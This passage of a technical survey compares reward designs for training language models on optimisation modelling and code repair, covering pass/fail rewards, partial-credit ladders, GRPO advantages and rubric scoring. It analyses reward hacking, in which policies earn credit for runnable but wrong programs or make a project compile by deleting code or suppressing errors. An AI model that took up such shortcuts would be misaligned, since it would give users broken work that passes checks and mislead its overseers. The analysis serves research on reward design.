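Another task assigns departments to cities. Some pairs of departments communicate, at a cost that depends on the cities they are in. Let $x_{pi}$ be 1 if department $p$ goes to city $i$. The cost for departments $p$ and $q$ depends on the products $x_{pi} x_{qj}$. A linear model needs new variables $y_{ij}$ in place of these products.

GPT-5.5 made each $y_{ij}$ a yes-or-no variable and used the textbook constraints for a product:

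$$y_{ij} \le x_{pi}, \qquad y_{ij} \le x_{qj}, \qquad y_{ij} \ge x_{pi} + x_{qj} - 1.$$

The expert reference lets $y_{ij}$ take any value from 0 to 1 and ties its row and column sums to the assignments:

$$\sum_j y_{ij} = x_{pi} \text{ for each } i, \qquad \sum_i y_{ij} = x_{qj} \text{ for each } j.$$

If $p$ is in city 1 and $q$ is in city 2, every row except the first and every column except the second must sum to 0. Only $y_{12}$ can then be positive, and it must be 1. The sum constraints therefore make the $y$ variables whole numbers, so the model doesn't need to declare them as integers.

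Suppose there are two cities, and communication costs 4 if the departments share a city and 10 if they don't. The relaxed model may place half of each department in each city. GPT-5.5's constraints then require only $y_{ij} \ge 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, so all four variables can be zero, which makes the communication cost zero. In the expert's version the four variables must add up to 1, so the communication cost is at least 4, which is also the true minimum.

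The expert reference has 288 yes-or-no variables, while GPT-5.5's model has 5,472. The solver took 20.75 seconds on the reference and 3,693 seconds on GPT-5.5's model, about 178 times as long. Li and colleagues caution that the models differ both in their linking constraints and in which variables they declare as whole numbers, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Why nothing simpler replaces a timed run

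Smaller formulations often take longer to solve, so training cannot reliably use size as a substitute for timing them. Li and colleagues found 735 correct programs that had no more variables, linear constraints or nonzero coefficients than the expert reference and were smaller on at least one count. Of these, 449 (61.1%) took longer to solve than the reference, including 346 that took at least twice as long. Of the 317 programs with both fewer variables and fewer linear constraints, 181 (57.1%) were slower.

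Those shares are only a little below the two thirds for all correct programs, so a smaller formulation is only slightly less likely to be slower than the expert's. One reason is that many expert techniques deliberately add constraints, as formulation B of the site problem does. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which trains the model SAGE for solver efficiency, credits SAGE's gains more to fewer nonzero coefficients than to fewer variables. But the first criterion above already counts nonzero coefficients, and most of the programs that meet it were still slower than the expert's.

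The strength of the LP relaxation would have predicted the result for department relocation, but not for the technology mix, which has no integer variables and is therefore identical to its LP relaxation.

Even solver time can mislead, because the program first has to build the model. In a shift-scheduling task, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 122B wrote formulations with the same valid schedules, and the judge credited both with the intended technique:

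| | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 6.9 s | 547.5 s |
| Solver time | 566.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Building and solving | 573.4 s | 549.6 s |

Qwen's program is 274 times as fast by solver time, but only 4% faster when building time is included. Across 4,148 comparisons with the expert reference, adding building time changed which program was faster in 357 cases (8.6%). In 235 of those, the language model's program became the faster one. A reward based on solver time alone would therefore sometimes favour the program that takes longer overall.

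For a problem that someone solves only once, the wait for the language model often matters more than the time to build the model or the time to solve it. In 56% of the correct runs, writing the program took longer than building and solving the model combined.

### Asking for an efficient model

Asking language models for the faster formulation might be enough if they know it but don't write it unprompted. When Li and colleagues requested only code, their prompts already included a general instruction to be efficient, and the gap remained. They did not run the same tasks without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

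Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, made that comparison for constraint problems. Three language models wrote solvers for 100 problems, each with many instances, in plain Python, in Python with Google's OR-Tools, and in MiniZinc with the same solver. The plain prompt contained only a request for a correct solver. The efficiency prompt added a request for efficiency and suggested techniques such as tighter bounds and symmetry breaking. The table gives the share of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds, first with the plain prompt and then with the efficiency prompt.

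| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 29.1%, 29.5% | 63.4%, 63.0% | 60.6%, 64.0% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 43.9%, 36.5% | 70.2%, 71.1% | 71.6%, 72.2% |
| MiniZinc | 30.0%, 26.9% | 52.2%, 54.1% | 54.4%, 50.8% |

The efficiency prompt did little for the two stronger models and lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by more than seven points with OR-Tools. The median speed-up was between 1.03 and 1.12. In the two Python settings, 40% to 63% of the instances that both versions solved were slower with the efficiency prompt, but about half would be slower by chance if the prompt had no effect.

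The averages hide large changes in both directions. In one bus-scheduling problem, the goal is to minimize the number of shifts, and the data include a lower bound on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex treated this bound as the answer, fixed the number of shifts at that value and removed the objective. Whenever the true minimum was higher, the model it wrote had no solution, and accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. In a route problem, the efficiency prompt led to a big-M constraint instead of a conditional one, which gave the OR-Tools solver less usable information. In a puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex added so many redundant constraints that a 40-line model grew to 156 lines and no longer solved any instance correctly.

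The same language model did well when it used constraints the solver already supports. On the few MiniZinc problems where it used the built-in constraint for round trips, the median speed-up was 5.5, and accuracy did not drop noticeably on any of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models should mainly translate the problem, and that someone should check any search optimisation the models add.

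Asking for efficiency seems to work better for ordinary programs. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) added one sentence about time complexity to prompts for 202 LeetCode problems. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 wrote clearly more efficient code in all five programming languages tested, while Llama-3.3 improved only modestly. In *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026), asking for energy-efficient code often lowered energy use, but not reliably across tasks and models. Programming exercises often have a well-known faster algorithm that a model can recall, whereas the speed of a formulation depends on what the solver does with it, which is harder to predict from the text.

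### Whether pass/fail training causes the gap

A reward that ignores solving time would help explain why correct models are so often slow, but EfficientOpt doesn't test this, and the developers of the 11 language models have mostly not published the rewards they trained on. The language models may also write conventional formulations because these are common in textbooks and online code, or because they couldn't time their programs before submitting them.

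The benchmark's appendix covers five models fine-tuned for optimisation, including both sizes of SIRL, whose reward is public. They solved too few tasks for a useful comparison:

| Model | Correct (of 561) | Could not compile or lacked the required function | Other code errors | Time or memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptMATH 32B | 137 | 11 | 212 | 108 |
| SIRL 32B | 118 | 34 | 164 | 149 |
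| LLMOPT 14B | 36 | 20 | 377 | 63 |
| OptMATH 7B | 1 | 401 | 146 | 9 |
| SIRL 7B | 0 | 504 | 57 | 0 |

SIRL 7B averaged 62% on its developers' five benchmarks but solved none of the problems here, mostly because its programs weren't in the form the test required. Its score is therefore weak evidence about which formulations it would use.

SIRL 32B ran into time or memory limits more often than OptMATH 32B, which was trained on worked examples. This is only weak evidence that SIRL tends to write models that take more time or memory to solve. More of SIRL's programs avoided code errors and so could reach a limit, and the two models' training data also differed. The limits were also tight. Each program had 2 GiB of memory, and more than a tenth of the general models' correct runs used more than that.

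Li and colleagues left the timings of all five out of their efficiency comparison. To isolate the effect of the reward, someone would have to time one language model's correct formulations of the same problems before and after training it on the value check.

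## Partial credit in optimisation modelling

SIRL 7B solved none of the EfficientOpt tasks. Further training on those tasks with a pass/fail reward would teach it almost nothing, because nearly every group would contain only failures. Other hard problems cause the same trouble to a lesser degree.

*Partial credit* is a reward above the minimum for an output that is incorrect but passes some of the checks. In optimisation modelling, the reward usually rises in steps, with one for containing code and one for each stage of the solver check (running, finding a feasible solution and matching the label). A program that runs but returns the wrong value then scores higher than one that crashes, so a group of outputs can still change the policy even if none is correct. This is meant to help the policy learn to write programs that run, and then correct ones, but the policy may stay on the lower steps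 because they reward programs that aren't useful.

### When a wrong program pays better

Suppose a correct formulation earns 1, a feasible but wrong one earns 0.4, and a crash earns nothing. The policy can either write a simple formulation that always runs but leaves out a difficult constraint, so its value is always wrong, or attempt the full formulation, which is right 35% of the time and crashes otherwise.

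| Expected reward | Simple formulation | Full formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0.35 |

Partial credit favours the formulation that never solves the problem, and a pass/fail reward favours the other one.

The result depends on the crashes. If the full formulation were right 35% of the time, ran with a wrong value 30% of the time and crashed 35% of the time, it would earn $0.35 + 0.30 \times 0.4 = 0.47$ and come out ahead. More generally, let $a$ be the share of attempts that are right, $k$ the share that crash, and $c$ the reward for a wrong program that runs. The attempts earn $a + (1 - a - k)c$ on average, which is less than $c$ exactly when

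$$c > \frac{a}{a + k}.$$

As crashes become rare, the right-hand side approaches 1 and the simple formulation loses its advantage, unless the policy has already stopped attempting the full formulation.

The same inequality applies to GRPO. If $a$ and $k$ are the shares of correct and crashing programs in a group, the group's mean reward is $a + (1 - a - k)c$, so a wrong program that runs gets a positive advantage exactly when $c > a/(a+k)$. In a group of five with one correct program, three wrong ones that run, and one crash, $a/(a+k)$ is 0.5, so the three wrong programs get a positive advantage if $c$ is above 0.5.

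| Reward for a wrong program that runs | Advantage: correct | Advantage: wrong but runs | Advantage: crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail) | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | +1.95 | −0.34 | −0.92 |
| 0.7 | +1.15 | +0.24 | −1.87 |

With a reward of 0.7, training makes the three wrong programs more likely and reinforces the correct one only slightly more than half as strongly as it would with a pass/fail reward.

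Lowering the partial credit for running doesn't help in a group with no correct program. If one program runs and four crash, the one that runs gets an advantage of +2.00 and the others get −0.50, whether the credit is 0.1 or 0.7, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group.

### A ladder that did worse than pass/fail

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, compared the two kinds of reward on resource-allocation problems, which state all their numbers in ordinary sentences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SIRL's starting model, with GRPO in groups of five. One run used a pass/fail reward. Another used a ladder that adds up the following:

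- 0.05 if the response contains code that the scorer can extract;
- 0.10 if the code runs;
- 0.10 if the solver reports an optimal solution, or 0.05 if it reports only a feasible one;
- 0.05 if the number of variables matches the reference;
- up to 0.20 for the share of the reference constraints that the returned plan satisfies;
- up to 0.20 for a value close to the true optimum, calculated as $0.20\,e^{-10g}$, where $g$ is the relative gap.

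These steps add up to at most 0.70. If the value and all the variables match the reference to within one part in ten thousand, the response earns 1 instead.

The table applies this ladder to the original workshop problem, assuming the reference has two constraints, one on hours and one on the number of tables.

| Response | Plan returned | Value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code crashes | none | none | 0.05 |
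| Copies 40 hours as 400 | 6 tables, 185 chairs | 6,030 | 0.40 |
| Minimises instead of maximising | nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Omits the limit on tables | 8 tables | 640 | 0.57 |
| Allows fractional chairs | 6 tables, 5 chairs | 630 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 6 tables, 5 chairs | 630 | 1.00 |

The ladder doesn't rank wrong formulations by how much repair they need. A single extra zero loses more reward than minimising the objective instead of maximising it. The minimising program could even drop both constraints and still earn 0.50, because a plan to make nothing violates neither. This would fail on problems that require some minimum output, but here a program can get 0.50 while ignoring most of the problem text.

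Gao and colleagues tested the trained models on 248 problems. Of these, 132 had 2 to 11 variables, the range used in training, and the other 116 had 12 to 20.

| Training | All 248 | 2–11 variables (132) | 12–20 variables (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Pass/fail | 44.0% | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| Pass/fail, adaptive choice of problems | 44.8% | 80.3% | 4.3% |
| Partial credit | 30.2% | 56.8% | 0.0% |

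Training with partial credit more than doubled the untrained model's score, but the resulting model solved 34 fewer problems than the one trained with pass/fail rewards. The larger problems account for only eight of those 34. The gap is about three times its standard error, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it. A bad training run might explain it, since each figure appears to come from a single run and runs in this study could go badly wrong. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models that had already learned from worked examples. One model's score fell from 7.7% to 0%, while the next model's rose from 17.3% to 22.2%.

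They suspect reward hacking, with the policy earning reward for the lower steps instead of learning to write correct programs. A count of how many of the trained model's outputs stopped at each step would help to test this, but they don't report one.

The main difficulty in these problems was copying numbers. In 62.8% of the untrained model's failures, the program had the correct counts of variables and constraints but returned the wrong value. A program with the right numbers is no more likely to crash than one with the wrong numbers, so the choice between a safe formulation and an ambitious one doesn't fit these problems very well.

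Near misses are a more likely route. Gao and colleagues describe a GPT-5 formulation with 12 variables and 13 constraints in which one coefficient was in the wrong constraint, which moved the optimum from 581.41 to 580.06. If the returned plan satisfied all the original constraints, the ladder would give this program a reward of about 0.695. In a group that also contains crashes, such a program can get a positive advantage, and training then reinforces the misplaced coefficient along with the rest of the program. The untrained model solved 33 test problems and produced code that failed to run on about 48, so $a/(a+k)$ was about 0.41 at the start, well below the reward for a near miss.

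The experiment also provides little evidence about the case partial credit is meant for, in which the model rarely passes. The untrained model already solved a quarter of the test problems in the training range. If a policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, 76% of its groups of five attempts contain at least one pass, so the pass/fail reward already provided a frequent training signal.

When groups of failures are the problem, they can be avoided without changing the reward. The adaptive run in the table chose training problems by how often the policy solved others of the same size. It solved two more test problems than the ordinary pass/fail run, too few to show a benefit.

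Imitation did better than any of these rewards. When Gao and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate correct programs for problems in the same size range, it solved 51.2%. They also trained a model only to extract the numbers into a structured file, and the original base model then wrote the program from that file. Together, the two models solved 58.1% overall and 99.2% of the problems in the training size range. Imitation corrects each number where it appears, while even a detailed reward gives the whole program a single score.

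### Two studies with lower steps

*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with far fewer levels. Dynamic programming deals with decisions over several periods, where each decision affects the situation in the next. The model earns 0.2 if the program it writes runs and returns an answer of the right type, and another 0.8 if the answer is correct.

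One of their examples is a warehouse that can hold at most 3 units at the end of each period. Demand is 1 or 2 units with equal probability, and the company must meet it at once. Each production run costs \$4 plus \$1 per unit, each unit left over costs \$1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.8. At least one unit always leaves, so the company can have 4 units available before demand arrives. Starting with an empty warehouse, the lowest expected cost is about \$28.05. Several leading language models missed that the limit applies only at the end of the period. A program that never allows more than 3 units, even before demand arrives, would return about \$29.07 and receive a reward of 0.2, the same as a program that prints zero.

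Zhou and colleagues argue for partial credit because a wrong formulation can contain correct parts, such as the right recurrence with the wrong index. But their reward only checks that the program runs and returns a suitable answer, so it can't detect those parts. They also warn that setting this reward too high could lead the policy to keep producing programs that run but are wrong.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 113,000 synthetic worked examples, and it then solved 34.1% of their 132 test problems. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 8,100 problems raised this to 58.3%. Without the worked examples, GRPO raised the score only from 9.1% to 23.5%, so the small reward for code that runs did not make up for their absence. These runs show that reinforcement learning can work well with a small amount of partial credit, but not how much the partial credit contributed.

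Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026), in *MiniOpt*, varied the reward itself. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, first on 1,000 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on 4,585 problems. A response in the wrong format scores −4. Otherwise its score is the sum of three parts:

- 1 for the format;
- 0.2 for each of five headings in the reasoning (sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints), or −1 if there are none;
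- 2 for a correct value, −1.5 for a wrong value, or −2 if there is no program that runs.

Zhao and colleagues say this reward mainly evaluates whether the model captures the problem's structure. But the second part of the reward only checks for the headings, so a response can earn that part with nonsense underneath them.

They tried three settings for the last part. The middle column below gives the reward for a wrong value on a scale where a failed program gets 0 and a correct one gets 1.

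| Correct, wrong, failed | Rescaled reward for a wrong value | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1.5, −2 | 0.125 | 59.65% |
| 2, 0, −1 | 0.33 | 59.36% |
| 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 57.40% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reward needs to distinguish wrong answers from failed programs, but the evidence is weak. The average score has a standard error of about 1.6 points and weights all eight benchmarks equally, although one has only 18 problems. The third setting also halved the difference in reward between a correct program and a failed one, from 4 to 2, while the rewards for format and headings stayed the same. It may therefore have done worse because correctness counted for less.

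A second, slightly more informative test replaced the full reward with a final-answer signal alone. The model then solved 1,668 of the 2,468 problems across all the benchmarks, compared with 1,720 under the full reward. MAMO Complex accounted for 18 of the 52-problem difference. Some of the extra credit may therefore have helped, but the test doesn't separate the effects of rewarding the format, the headings and the step for running code. It too appears to rest on one run.

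### Which explanations fit

The studies differ in several ways that could matter. The last row uses the same scale as before, with 0 for a crash and 1 for a correct program.

| | Gao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | 3 billion |
| Worked examples first | none | 113,000 | 1,000 |
| Solved before reinforcement learning | 13.3% | 34.1% | 27.2% |
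| Problems for reinforcement learning | about 430, all of one type | about 8,100 | 4,585 |
| Highest reward for a wrong program | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.125 |

Partial credit isn't always harmful, since both MiniOpt settings that included a step for running code did at least as well as the one without it. It also isn't always necessary, since a plain pass/fail reward raised Gao and colleagues' model from 13.3% to 44.0%.

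The lack of worked examples can't by itself explain why their ladder did badly, because the pass/fail run started from the same untrained model. MiniOpt still averaged 56.6% when Zhao and colleagues left out the worked examples. But a poor starting point could make a high step more harmful, because a policy that often crashes satisfies the inequality more easily.

The amount of partial credit a wrong program can earn remains a good candidate explanation. Such a program could earn more than three times as much under Gao and colleagues' reward as under Zhou and colleagues', enough to get a positive advantage in many groups that contain a correct program. On this scale, SIRL's first-stage reward comes to 0.33 and the reward in Tan's Dafny experiment to 0.1.

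What the steps measure may matter as much as the ladder's height. The two lower ladders reward a program for running, which a correct program also has to do. Gao and colleagues also reward a value near the optimum, which a program can reach with the wrong constraints. Their experiment can't separate the effect of these steps from the effect of height. Scaling their whole ladder down so that wrong programs earn at most 0.2 would test the height, and ending it at feasibility would test the later steps. They mention the second option but did not try it. Either test would need several runs per reward, because chance could explain all the differences between the three MiniOpt settings.

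### Scoring the solution instead of the model

Closeness to the optimum is a more meaningful measure when the language model writes the solution itself, because a delivery route 10% longer than the best one is still usable. If the model instead writes a formulation whose value is 10% off, the formulation is wrong and may be much further off with new data.

In *NP-ENGINE*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write solutions to ten kinds of problem, including the travelling salesman problem, without calling a solver. A program checks that each solution is valid and compares it with one from a heuristic, a fast method that finds good but not necessarily optimal solutions. For a route, the quality $r$ is the length of the heuristic's route divided by the length of the model's, so a route twice as long as the heuristic's has $r = 0.5$. A response in the right format earns $1 + r$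 if its solution is valid and −0.5 if it isn't.

This reward measures what the user wants, but it still favours caution. Suppose the policy can always write a valid route with $r = 0.4$, which earns 1.4. It could instead try for $r = 0.9$, which earns 1.9 if the route is valid and −0.5 if it misses a city. Trying for the better route raises the expected reward only if that route is valid more than 79% of the time.

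After training, the share of valid solutions rose from 29.6% to 93.1%. The average quality, counting invalid solutions as zero, rose from 14.6% to 46.6%. Dividing the average quality by the share of valid solutions gives the quality of the valid ones alone:

| Type of problem | Valid before | Valid after | Quality of valid solutions before | Quality of valid solutions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
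| Graph clustering | 11.0% | 89.7% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Scheduling | 40.0% | 85.0% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Graph partitioning | 67.0% | 99.0% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Subset selection | 26.7% | 93.7% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Path planning | 3.5% | 98.2% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In four of the five categories, nearly all the improvement came from writing valid solutions more often, not from writing better ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the few problems the untrained model could solve were probably easier.

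Better routes were possible. In the tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 wrote valid solutions to only 74.0% of the path-planning problems, but those solutions had an average quality of 0.88. The heavy penalty for invalid routes may have kept the smaller model from exploring shorter routes, or a model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to find them without running code.

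## Partial credit in code repair

A patch for a project that no longer compiles can fail, repair the project, or make it compile while damaging it. Deleting the function that contains the error may be enough to make the project compile, and the compiler can't distinguish that from a real repair. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how a reward should treat patches that only make the project compile.

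The tasks are compilation failures in C and C++ projects. The median project has 1,339 source files, but the median repair changes three lines. The model works as an agent, with up to 50 steps to read and edit files, run commands, compile, and end the run with a "finish" command. The tasks have no tests, so a second language model, Kimi-K2.5, judges whether a patch that compiles does the same thing as the developer's repair.

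The experiment has four training settings:

| Setting | Starts from | Doesn't compile | Only compiles | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile-only | base model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Binary | layered run, step 239 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layered | base model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Layered with step scores | layered run, step 239 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last setting, Kimi-K2.5 also scores every step of a run that compiles. Steps that move towards the repair score high, and rereading a file scores low. These scores change how the update is spread over the run's steps, but not the run's reward. Suppose three equally long steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the run has a positive advantage, each step's weight is its score divided by the average, which gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If the advantage is negative, the order reverses, so the least useful step gets the largest penalty.

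### What the middle score changed

With the compile-only reward, the share of patches that compiled rose quickly and then fell, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or declined slightly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning shortcuts that satisfy the compiler. But shortcuts alone would have kept the compile rate high, so its later fall suggests that training was also unstable.

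The other three runs share their first 239 steps. The table shows their results at the end of the comparison. All rows except the two about training runs give results on 400 test tasks.

| | Binary | Layered | Layered with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs | 47.5% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| Patches that compile | 84.3% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Text edits that apply | 71.7% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Training runs ended with "finish" | 76.4% | 79.3% | 84.2% |
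| Training runs that reached the step limit | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Average steps per test task | not given | 23.5 | 17.0 |

The base model repaired 38.5%, so layered training gained almost ten percentage points. The binary run ended only two tasks behind the layered one, a difference well within chance. The model trained with the binary reward handled its tools worse and ended fewer runs properly, but this barely affected the number of correct repairs. Because the binary run had already trained with partial credit for 239 steps, the experiment can't show whether a binary reward would have worked from the start, when correct repairs are rarest and partial credit should help most.

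In the layered run, a patch that only compiled earned the middle score of 0.5. That is high compared with the lower steps in optimisation modelling, but it was below the average of about 0.67, so the incentive to settle for such a patch was weak. As in optimisation modelling, this doesn't help in groups with no correct patch, where training favours shortcuts that compile over patches that don't.

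The evidence for the step scores is stronger. Of the 400 tasks, 36 were solved only with them and 16 only without them, a difference that would be unlikely if the two models were equally good. But the test doesn't account for variation between training runs, and each setting appears to have had only one run.

Kimi-K2.5 supplied the rewards, the step scores and the final verdicts, so its errors as a judge could also affect the results. Human reviewers checked 400 of its verdicts and agreed with 90%. They rejected 24 of the 200 patches it had accepted, 11 of them because the patch only suppressed the error message. They also accepted 16 of the 200 it had rejected. Correcting the test results for these error rates gives true repair rates of about 45% for the layered run and 50% with step scores, so most of the gain remains.

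All four settings also filtered out attempts that failed for outside reasons, such as a container that didn't start. Li and colleagues say that training often collapsed in preliminary runs without parts of this filter, so the rewards alone don't explain why the layered run was stable.

### The fraction of tests passed

If a task has tests, the reward can be the fraction of them that a program passes. Suppose the task is to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list, which is the most entries one can keep, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. The table shows what three wrong programs return on four tests. The third has the right algorithm but uses "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than".

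| Test | Correct answer | Length of the list | Number of distinct values | Right algorithm, one wrong symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10, 2, 5, 5, 3, 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Fraction passed | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first and third programs tie, although one is a single symbol away from correct and the other contains no algorithm. The first two tests both use a sorted list without repeats, so a program can pass them by counting entries. The second program scores highest with the wrong method. In a GRPO group of these three, it gets an advantage of +1.41 and the nearly correct program gets −0.71.

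Some rewards give even more credit for easy progress. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.6 for running and printing anything, and only 0.4 more for passing every test. *RefineRL* (2026) instead reduces partial credit by squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. In the example, this lowers the scores to 0.25, 0.56 and 0.25 but does not change their order.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding the fraction of tests passed with a pass/fail reward in otherwise identical runs. The runs used GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table gives the share of test problems solved in one attempt and within 16.

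| Model and method | 1 attempt: pass/fail | 1 attempt: fraction | 16 attempts: pass/fail | 16 attempts: fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With the first model and GRPO, using the fraction as the reward sped up early training, but the advantage later disappeared. Switching from the fraction to pass/fail after the first third of training didn't help either.

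To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 tasks on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. An update on one of these groups of 16 hardly changed the probability of a known correct program. A language model compared the sampled programs with the correct one and classified 318 of the groups as containing both nearly correct programs, which had the right approach with a small error, and programs with a wrong approach. In 116 of these groups, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. On one task, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

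Easy tests make this worse because there are so many of them. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests already had a pass rate of at least 80%. Their method, VeRPO, gives less weight to tests that the policy usually passes and to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others. It also adds a separate reward for passing every test.

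They trained the model to revise its program over up to four turns and tested it on problems from the contest site Codeforces:

| Reward | Solved |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Fraction of tests | 29.4% |
| Reweighted tests | 37.6% |
| VeRPO without the reweighted tests | 34.7% |
| VeRPO | 40.4% |

Without the reweighted tests, VeRPO loses about six of its nine points over ordinary GRPO, so the other three or so must come from its other changes. With a single turn, its average gain across all the benchmarks was only 1.3 points, which is closer to the result of Li, Liu and colleagues, who also weighted tests by difficulty and found no benefit. Reweighting can't correct the subsequence example, because the program that counts distinct values also passes the hardest test that any of the three programs passes.

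### Locating the error

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) adds a check on the method a program uses. A language model reads a correct reference solution and lists constraints on the algorithm, such as the kind of loop or data structure. The reward is the fraction of tests passed if the program meets all the constraints, and 0 otherwise. If the constraints for the subsequence task require comparing pairs of entries, the first two programs drop to 0 and the nearly correct one keeps its 0.5.

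The method, EGCA, then looks for the place where a nearly correct program goes wrong:

- it runs the program and the reference on the first test that the program fails, and records the variables after each block of code;
- a language model acting as debugger finds the first block where the two runs differ in substance;
- the whole advantage goes to the tokens in that block, and the rest of the program gets none.

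On the list 1, 3, 3, 5, the two runs diverge when comparing the second 3 with the first, because the faulty program extends the subsequence and the reference doesn't. Ordinary GRPO would spread the penalty over the whole program, while EGCA puts it on the block with the wrong symbol.

This works if the advantage is negative. But if the three programs from the example form a group, their rewards are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the nearly correct program has a positive advantage. The formula then raises the probability of the block with the error, and Kumar and colleagues make no exception for this case. This problem should be less common when the group contains many correct programs, and about 45% of their training samples were correct.

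They trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and tested it on two sets of short Python exercises:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| EGCA, random block | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| EGCA, last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| EGCA, first difference | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| EGCA, first difference, weaker debugger | 78.9% | 66.1% |

The order of the results supports the idea that the first difference is the right target, but the gains are small. EGCA solves about five more of HumanEval's 164 problems than GRPO does, and training takes 18% longer.

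The last row shows how much EGCA depends on the debugger. When the debugger had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, EGCA did no better than GRPO. Kumar and colleagues argue that the policy isn't simply learning the debugger's programming skill, because even with the small debugger it scored eight points higher than the debugger on HumanEval, but the policy was already almost eight points ahead before training.

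The constraints can also reject correct programs. A faster algorithm for the subsequence problem avoids comparing every pair, so it could pass all four tests and still earn 0. Kumar and colleagues say such cases appear rare in their data and suggest skipping the constraints when a program passes every test.

### Runs that succeed equally

Partial credit distinguishes between failed attempts, but successful attempts still all get the same reward. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects agents that repair reported bugs in real projects. One agent may go straight to the faulty function and make a clean change, while another may reread the same files, run the same tests repeatedly and submit a clumsy patch. If both patches pass the tests, both runs get a reward of 1.

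Han and colleagues argue that runs can grow longer because the reward doesn't depend on length or patch quality, so an unnecessary step carries no penalty if the run still succeeds. Such a reward allows longer runs but doesn't by itself favour them.

Their remedy is a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model writes for each bug. It covers which files and functions the agent should look at, what kind of change it should make, whether it avoids pointless repetition, and how many steps are reasonable. A learned judge then gives the finished run a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

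$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the patch fails the tests,} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if it passes,} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.7$, four runs might score as follows:

| Run | Tests | Rubric score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clean patch | pass | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Long, clumsy patch | pass | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Right function, wrong change | fail | 0.6 | 0.18 |
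| Wrong file | fail | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Every passing run earns at least 0.4 more than every failing one, so a good rubric score can't make up for a failed test.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with one based on tests alone, starting from the same fine-tuned models. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before reinforcement learning | 37.8% | 59.2% |
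| Solved after training on tests alone | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Solved after training with the rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| Tokens per issue, tests alone | 29,800 | 30,600 |
| Tokens per issue, rubric | 26,800 | 27,600 |

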